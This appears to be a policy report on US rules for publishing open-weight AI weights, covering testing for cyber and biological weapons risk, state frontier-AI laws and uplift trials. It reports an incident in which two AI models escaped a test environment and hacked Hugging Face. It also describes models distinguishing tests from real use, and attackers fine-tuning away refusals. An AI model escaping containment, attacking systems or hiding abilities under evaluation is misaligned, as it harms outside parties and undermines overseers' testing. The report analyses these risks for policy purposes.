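# US promotion of open-weight AI models and safeguards against catastrophic risk

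## Open weights and the two aims of the July 2025 AI Action Plan

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the model's network acts on another. Training adjusts billions of weights in small steps until the model's output is useful. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files, free software and enough computing power can run the model.

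An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to the developer's service. Since July 2025 the US government has encouraged American companies to publish weights, partly to compete with Chinese developers who already do so. It has also asked its own experts to test the most advanced models for how much they could help someone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Both aims come from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

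### What publication allows

People most commonly use published weights to run the model on their own hardware. A hospital can process patient records without sending them to a vendor, and a startup can build a product without worrying that the vendor will retire the model. Researchers can trace which internal activity goes with which answer, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Anyone can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data or tasks to change what it can or will do. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, so small firms and university groups can afford it.

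People with bad intentions can also download and modify open-weight models. A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful use harder. On a closed service, many safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that check requests and answers, and staff who close suspicious accounts. A download includes only the safeguards the developer built into the weights. These are chiefly training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes gaps in its knowledge where the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. Someone who holds the weights can try to undo both by training the model on examples of compliance to wear down the refusals and on technical texts to fill the gaps. The effort required varies with the safeguard, but the releaser (the company, institute or agency that publishes the weights) cannot stop anyone from trying.

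A test of the model as released is therefore weak evidence about the modified version an attacker would use. Some releasers run a harsher test, malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which they fine-tune their own model to be as dangerous as possible and then measure its abilities. They do this to estimate uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using the model. They can compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said that extra measures apply. They can also assess marginal risk, the risk the release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If releasers share the results, they usually do so in the model card (some companies call it a system card), which describes a model's abilities, tests and risks.

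Publishing weights is also permanent. A releaser can take down its download page or put out a corrected version, but copies that others have already downloaded keep working. A closed developer that discovers misuse can add a filter the same day or switch the model off. *Recommendations*, part of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, says that once a capability is out in an open-weight model, removing it from circulation may be impossible, so restrictions work best before that point. The weights also stay fixed while fine-tuning methods and the tools people attach to models keep improving, so a judgement made on release day has to hold for years. Users like open models partly for this permanence, since nobody can take away or quietly alter the one they depend on.

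NTIA had considered whether the government should restrict open-weight releases. It found too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government instead monitor open models by gathering evidence and comparing it with thresholds set for each risk. The government would also prepare a range of possible responses, up to limits on publishing weights, for when an indicator crossed its threshold.

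### The plan's case for open models

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, his assistant for national security. The plan does not bind companies. The White House calls its contents "policy recommendations" that the administration can deliver. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presents it as the governing strategy, alongside executive orders as recent as June 2026.

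The section on open models takes up about a page and treats "open-source" and "open-weight" models together, though open source usually implies publishing more than the weights. The section first gives practical reasons for encouraging them. Startups can use open models flexibly without depending on a closed provider. Open models also suit the many businesses and governments that cannot send their sensitive data to a vendor. Academic researchers often need both a model's weights and its training data to run rigorous experiments, though releasing the weights alone meets only part of that need.

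The White House also wants the country to have "leading open models founded on American values", because open models could become world standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and so have "geostrategic value". The section does not name China, but commentators quickly made the connection. *The White House's plan for open models*, a commentary in Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, links the passage to Chinese developers' efforts to win over Western programmers with model families such as Qwen, which are good tools for research. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) adds that the support was somewhat unexpected, since members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared.

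Rivalry with China is a reason both to publish open weights and to withhold them. Developers around the world will build on Chinese weights if American companies publish nothing good, but Chinese laboratories can download whatever American companies publish. The plan's section on open models includes only the argument for publishing.

Five recommendations follow the reasons:

- Create a better financial market for computing power. Companies that want it at scale must often sign long contracts with the giant cloud providers, which most academics and many startups cannot afford, and the White House suggests spot and forward markets like those for commodities.
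- Work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme at the National Science Foundation.
- Build that pilot into a lasting operation.
- Publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development.
- Have NTIA bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-source and open-weight models.

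Only the last of these mentions open models. The rest would help anyone who trains or studies AI on a small budget. NTIA is a slightly odd choice for the job of finding users for open models, because it had earlier considered when to restrict them. As the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out, NTIA ran the public consultation on open weights under President Biden.

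The White House calls the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and says government should create "a supportive environment". The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* summarises this as encouraging developers to release open models. That captures the tone, but the encouragement is indirect. Under the five recommendations, the government would neither pay companies to publish weights nor ask them to do anything first, such as run a safety test. Interconnects takes the White House's statement about developer choice to explain why there are so few open models from leading Western companies, which is that the companies decided against them.

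It is also hard to tell how much the "geostrategic value" of open-weight models has mattered since the plan's release. In August 2026 the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that the list omitted open-weight AI and that the White House science office still had to produce an AI plan.

### Testing for weapons risks, and who does it

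The second aim depends on an agency older than the plan. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's work as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. On 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the Action Plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

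In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The duties the statement gives CAISI are more measured. CAISI is to be industry's main contact in government for testing, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also examine foreign AI systems for backdoors, assess the state of international competition, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

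People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because it both held innovators to national-security standards and freed them from such standards. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), presented the change as the old core mission under a new name. The center's duties support MacKenzie's view on the dangers that matter most in an open release, since they still explicitly include weapons and cyberattacks. But the statement includes no power to compel testing, so a company can avoid it by declining to sign an agreement.

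The name has since changed again. President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The agency's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same duties as in 2025, but the agency's place in government may be changing. The administration planned in October to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Most documents relevant to open weights use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

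ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* counts seventeen separate tasks for this small agency in the Action Plan. The tasks relevant here come near the end of the plan (AGORA's online archive has a plain-text copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The White House warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national-security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies with expertise in these weapons. CAISI should also look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, and build and update the tests with national-security agencies and research institutions. NIST has since listed several published evaluations of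 Chinese open-weight models.

The White House justifies testing American models by arguing that, because America leads in AI, the risks in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have in the near future. This reasoning makes sense for closed models, where testing now shows what a rival may have built in a year or two, but not for open ones. When an American company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, adversaries and everyone else can get it the same day.

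The next section, on biosecurity, warns that AI could open "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" and proposes mostly measures outside the model. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from providers that screen the sequences and verify their customers, and the government would enforce this requirement instead of taking the institutions' word. Providers would get a way to share data about suspicious buyers. CAISI's role is again to build and maintain national-security evaluations.

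Screening works the same way whether a would-be attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook, which makes it attractive to anyone worried about open weights. However, *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that a customer can evade screening by buying harmless-looking fragments from different companies and joining them afterwards, and that providers have no way of noticing. The data-sharing measure is meant to address this. The funding rule also leaves a gap, since it doesn't cover buyers without federal money.

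The second problem Hopkins raises is which models CAISI should test. General language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen. Models trained on biological data could also increase the maximum possible harm, for instance by helping to design a pathogen that existing countermeasures do not stop. These models can be small by frontier standards (Hopkins's example, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters), but she argues that a very small number of them still deserve CAISI's attention, chosen by their training data and abilities as well as by size. The Action Plan refers only to "frontier" systems and does not define the word, so it is also unclear whether CAISI should test an ordinary open model that leads all other open models but lags the closed frontier.

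### Where the two aims meet, and where the text stops

The White House recognized that spreading AI and guarding against its risks could conflict. The plan's introduction lists principles that apply throughout, including one to "prevent our advanced technologies from being misused or stolen by malicious actors" and to watch for unforeseen risks. On a plain reading, this principle covers open models as much as closed ones.

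The plan comes closest to linking the two aims in a section on protecting American AI. In AGORA's copy, the White House says that government and companies must together weigh "the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies" against the country's security. An open-weight release raises nearly the same question. But the section's only recommendation is for agencies, including CAISI, to help companies defend their AI against hackers, insiders and other security threats. Those defenses protect against theft, which is unnecessary when weights are free to download. Elsewhere the White House wants to keep adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", and proposes tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. It does not explain how to reconcile that goal with publishing the models made using those chips.

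Suppose an American company is about to publish a strong model and has agreed to let CAISI test it. The testers find that, after some fine-tuning, the model gives real help to a novice trying to make a dangerous virus. The plan sets no threshold for how much help is too much. It does not require the company to have the model tested before publication or to wait for the result, and it names no official who could ask for a delay. It does not call for publishing the finding, although it does tell CAISI to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The only sentence that applies leaves release "fundamentally" up to the developer. That word may leave some room for exceptions, but the White House does not name any.

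The omission has a reasonable defence. The plan is a list of jobs for federal agencies, and the White House may have thought it too early to fix a trigger while the evidence was thin, as NTIA had thought about restrictions a year before. A badly chosen trigger could keep useful American models off the market and leave it to Chinese ones. The omission also takes away no legal power. NTIA had mentioned export-control law as one possible basis for restricting weights, though it had not examined the question closely. In ARI's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, its president, Brad Carson, took the plan as a whole to mean more oversight with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations", and welcomed the chance to learn about the big risks of frontier models.

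Testing without an agreed next step is workable for closed models, because if the government finds something alarming, it can talk to the developer while the developer can still change the service. With open weights, that discussion is too late unless it happens before release, so the lack of an agreed next step is a much more serious problem. NTIA's 2024 scheme paired each threshold with possible responses, but the Action Plan kept the testing without that pairing.

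The plan sets no safety standard that an open model must meet before release, and it does not say whether competition with China justifies accepting more danger. A later procedure could have set a standard, but *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the August 2026 framework for voluntary government testing before release would exempt lower-cost open models. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework's text.

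## What American rules require before weights are published

No federal rule requires an American company to have a model tested before it publishes the weights. The closest things to one are an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the August 2026 framework, a voluntary procedure that officials wrote to carry out the order. By all accounts so far, the framework does not cover open-weight models. California and New York have binding laws, but these apply only to developers of very large models and mostly require them to produce documents.

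### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about computer security. It gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find and patch software flaws together. Two months earlier, Anthropic had shown Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), finds complicated software vulnerabilities and can work out how to exploit them.

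Section 3 of the order, which covers new models, creates a category called the "covered frontier model", defined by a classified test. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's code-breaking and electronic-intelligence agency) and the cybersecurity agency CISA build a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model counts as covered. A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still building reaches that score. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the military.

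If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. The period in an earlier draft was up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE. Under the order, the 30 days run up to the planned release to partners, so the public could wait longer. Press accounts often describe the period as running up to public release instead.

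The sequence suits a closed model, because the developer can give one group access at a time and withdraw it later. The developer of an open-weight model that gave the weights to thirty partner firms would rely on all thirty not to leak them. It could avoid this risk by running the model on its own servers for the partners and publishing the weights afterwards, though the order does not mention this option.

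The threshold is secret, and the NSA's director both helps to set it and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because nobody outside it has the standing to catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is consulted on the design of the process but has no role in deciding whether a particular model is covered, so a releaser with a CAISI agreement still does not know whether the NSA considers its model covered.

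The order has no counterpart for biology. It does not contain the words "biological", "chemical" or "nuclear", and the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would fall below the threshold if it were mediocre at hacking. The Action Plan had asked for evaluations of both cyber and biological dangers a year earlier.

Supporters of open release can also point to a limit in section 3, which does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. But the limit applies only to that section, and the government has other powers, as Anthropic learned ten days later.

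### The exemption for open models

The framework introduced a distinction between open and closed models that the order does not make. Officials finished the framework by 1 August and reviewed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Fortune (2026).

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), published the same day, gives the fullest account of the contents. Several people briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, which excludes open models. Under another clause, the framework cannot be read as restricting open models after their release. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported the same exemption in Politico, citing three anonymous people. SmarterX, a company blog,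 cites a Reuters report that Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron would not be tested.

This is decent evidence, because several newsrooms with their own sources agree on the main point and no official is known to have denied it. But the sources had mostly heard about the same few meetings, and nobody has published the wording. A one-line paraphrase of a definition can easily drop a condition. The sources also told Axios that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined, so officials may have more discretion than the order's purely cyber benchmark suggests, and might, for instance, count a biological danger.

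The official reasons for the exemption are unknown. The White House declined to comment to Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Other people have suggested several:

- Open models are less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues point out that they do not yet match the top American models, so a procedure for the most advanced systems could leave them out without losing much.
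- The administration wants more of them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* guesses at this, after the recent fuss over Chinese open models.
- The procedure does not fit them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, and that treating them identically would add paperwork "without producing equal protection".

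Nvidia also has a clear interest in the exemption because it is a leading American publisher of open weights. Its staff took part in the meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had seen Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before. There is no reporting that any of this caused the exemption.

The Examiner's argument works for some parts of the procedure. During the review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. These precautions achieve little for files that anyone can download a month later. But the test itself matters even more for weights that nobody can recall. The capability gap is therefore the best reason for the exemption, though a temporary one.

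Officials told industry at a 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the administration's AI framework later, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) in the Daily Signal. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the framework could include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Neither article gives a date or a way to measure "frontier-level".

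Such an extension would be difficult in practice because someone has to notice that an open model has reached the frontier before its weights are public, and under the exemption nobody asks the developer to show the model to the government. The NSA could test the previous version after its release and extrapolate, or rely on the developer to come forward. With a small change to the framework, the government could invite any developer to have a model measured against the benchmark and keep the 30-day review for models that score above it.

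The framework also leaves out Chinese open models. It depends on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that", a person familiar with the discussions told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Limits on the use of Chinese models are a matter for separate negotiations. Testing only American open models would therefore burden them and not their main competitors, which may well have influenced the White House. But no official has publicly said that competition with China justifies skipping the test.

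### A procedure that outsiders cannot read

An exemption is hard to rely on when the text is secret. If a company first sells access to a model through its own service and publishes the weights six weeks later, the leaked definition doesn't settle whether the model was ever covered. A company that attended the meeting can call someone to ask, but a university laboratory or a startup may not know whom to call.

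Nolan (2026), also in Fortune, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Its defenders told Mitchell that national security was at stake and that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, conceded to her that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is a fairly good answer to the security argument, because a developer could learn who reviews its model and for how long without learning what is in the test.

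Gold (2026) first reported, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the coalition complained that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories because other developers don't know the rules. Smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The exemption weakens the complaint for open-source developers, but they can't be sure the rules don't apply to them without seeing the framework.

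The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, without oversight by Congress or the public. This overstates the text of the order, which lets developers decline to take part, but it is closer to the truth if companies believe that declining would hurt them.

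According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement over the documents in September, but the government then declined to produce them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the 30 October refusal letter and its index. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its account is specific. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the scheme. The grounds for refusal include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential advice.

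The other 28 records are messages to AI laboratories, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. So the government was already running the procedure five weeks before it finished the framework, and had treated at least one model as covered. Nothing in the index suggests that the model was open.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November. There has been no sign of a release since then, and as of early December, Americans publishing model weights still have only press reports to rely on.

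### What the government did to a closed developer

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice, even if the order disclaims it.

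A closed developer therefore faces a formally voluntary procedure and a government that has shown it will act without one. The government has not treated developers who release open weights in a comparable way. The argument for treating closed models more strictly is that they are more capable. They also caused that summer's most alarming incident, in July, when two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where most developers publish open weights. Mitchell cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions in five days.

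Yet the Commerce Department's remedy works only on closed models, such as those Anthropic switched off for 19 days and then restored. With open weights, the government would have to act before publication, and under the exemption the procedure would give it no advance notice. How far export controls apply to weights that anyone can download for free is a harder legal question. The exemption does not guarantee that the Commerce Department won't intervene in a release.

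### California and New York

The only binding rules written for frontier AI that apply to American developers releasing weights are in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes a weight release almost exactly.

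Whether a developer has to comply depends on the computation used to train its model and on its revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Developer | Duties at or before release | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|
| Trained no model above 10²⁶ operations | None | None |
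| Above 10²⁶, revenue up to $500 million | Publish a short report with the model's intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer | Report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Above 10²⁶, revenue over $500 million | The same report, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role; a published safety framework | Report incidents; follow the framework and keep it up to date |

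Few open-weight releases have come near the compute threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, well under half the threshold. Specialized biological models, such as the Evo 2 model that worried Hopkins, are too small and too narrow to count as frontier models. Someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals does not become a frontier developer unless they use more than 10²⁶ operations of their own.

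For a company above both thresholds, the law covers dangers that the federal order leaves out. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company sets its own capability thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one. But it must follow what it has published, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Meta or Google wrote that it would not publish the weights of a model above a certain biological capability, it would have to keep that commitment until it published a revised version with its reasons for the change.

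The definition also bears on competition with China. A developer can disregard information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". This exclusion covers information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a Chinese open-weight model. A large American developer can still argue in its assessment that a release adds little to what Chinese models already offer, but it cannot rely on this exclusion to do so.

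California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reporting will be harder for open-weight developers than for closed developers, which may discover misuse in their own logs. Open-weight developers can't see what happens on other people's computers and will probably learn of a disaster from news reports.

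New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have been the only American rule to prohibit a dangerous open-weight release outright. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. New York's law keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and adds a state office to oversee developers.

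The federal government has tried to remove such laws but has not yet displaced these two. In December 2025 Trump told agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for legislation, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, which covers algorithmic discrimination rather than frontier safety, and that a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. An executive order can direct government lawyers to sue but cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress's frontier AI bills were still proposals in early December. It is therefore safer for a releaser to plan to comply with both laws and check for a court order before the release date.

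### A worked case

A hypothetical Ohio company with annual revenue of $200 million has trained a general language model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and wants to publish the weights next month. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 5.4 × 10²⁵. California also counts later training. If the company used another 10²⁵ operations to teach the model to reason and use tools, the total is 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is under the threshold.

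This company has no AI-specific obligations to meet before it publishes the weights. Copyright, contract and fraud law apply to it as they do to any software firm. If the later training had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would have been 1.04 × 10²⁶. California would then require the company to publish a short report with the release, and New York would require similar disclosures from January 2027. The company would still be exempt from the safety framework and risk assessment requirements because of its revenue.

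A developer may do more than the rules require before it publishes a model's weights. It can ask CAISI for a voluntary test, and it can write to the NSA to ask whether the model would count as covered. The order lets any developer ask, though officials may reply that open models are exempt. The developer can also let companies that run hospitals or power grids use the model on its servers for a few weeks before release, to look for weaknesses in their own software. It can publish a model card with whatever tests it has run, or delay the release.

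American rules do not require a company to fine-tune its model for misuse and measure the result before publishing the weights, or to test whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. The company also does not have to tell the government about the release in advance, hire an outside evaluator, or compare its model with the Chinese models already available. If someone later uses the model to break into a computer, the June order directs federal prosecutors to make the intruder's case a priority, but the rules do not require the company to find out about the break-in.

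## The harms a release has to rule out: researchers' objections and the evidence

US rules let most developers who release AI models decide which dangers to check for. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, said in an interview (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*) that companies and government testers worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

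Casper co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Harvard study of how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a disaster. The study defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures used in California's frontier AI law. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Casper told Pazzanese that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This forecast is less damning for open release than it may sound, because those two categories cover nearly every model except the well-guarded closed ones, and it could come true without any open model playing a part.

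### Four objections and the replies to them

Casper's main objection is that people strip the safeguards from open models on a large scale. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and said that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary for CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, describes a pilot test of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse. The models generally did poorly, and the modified open models had almost no guardrails left.

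Supporters of open release can reply that a model's failure to refuse matters only if its answer would bring an attacker closer to a weapon. In biology it often wouldn't. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) say in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge. An article in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel adds that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions, and that many of the AI threats people expected remain hypothetical. The reply is good for biology, where experiments can partly test it, but much weaker for hacking, because a model that writes and runs code can carry out much of the attack itself.

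Hadley's second objection is that nobody can monitor a model running on someone's own computer. Many people run open models through cloud companies, which could in principle watch for misuse, but a careful attacker would avoid them.

The best answer here is that if only a few companies can run the strongest models, those companies also decide who may use them and can watch everyone who does. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a future in which AI or a small group of unelected people controls humanity. Its author opposes measures that would reserve advanced AI for "the blessed few", but accepts restrictions "narrowly tailored" to specific, measurable risks. This is an argument against a general ban on powerful open models, but it gives a releaser no reason to skip a test for a particular danger.

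A third worry is that someone discovers a model's dangers only after its release. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall published weights, which matters more if tests miss a danger. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning in Montreal, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that today's tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes him in support of more careful testing before open releases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

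Supporters reply that publishing the weights helps people find problems, because many more researchers can audit the model, try different approaches to safety and look for vulnerabilities together. James Zhang doubts that this collective defence will work in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders have to cover everything, and AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust in the most important systems. Safety research does still benefit from open weights, but researchers make their discoveries after the release, so they mostly help to make the next model safer.

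The last objection is that an old model can become more dangerous without anyone changing its weights. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, explain that software which lets a model plan, use other programs and act on the results can make it much more capable than the bare model, and can even produce help that the bare model would refuse to give. More computing power has a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text, which suggests that earlier tests with tight limits on text underestimated the models. A model's score at release is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of what it can do.

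A supporter can answer that defenders' tools improve too, and that by the time better attack tools exist, attackers will probably have a better model to use with them, so the old release adds little to the risk. The strength of this argument depends on whether other developers, particularly Chinese ones, publish better models.

### Trials of biological uplift

The claim that information is not the main obstacle is the easiest of these replies to test, and several groups tested it in 2025 and 2026. The largest hands-on trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet,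 and 76 to use the internet alone. They all worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Staff taught safety but not laboratory technique, and the AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, so AI made no detectable difference on the trial's main measure. It may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had more people reach the step in question for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned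 in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less likely to believe that it helps, while people who didn't have it became more likely to believe so.

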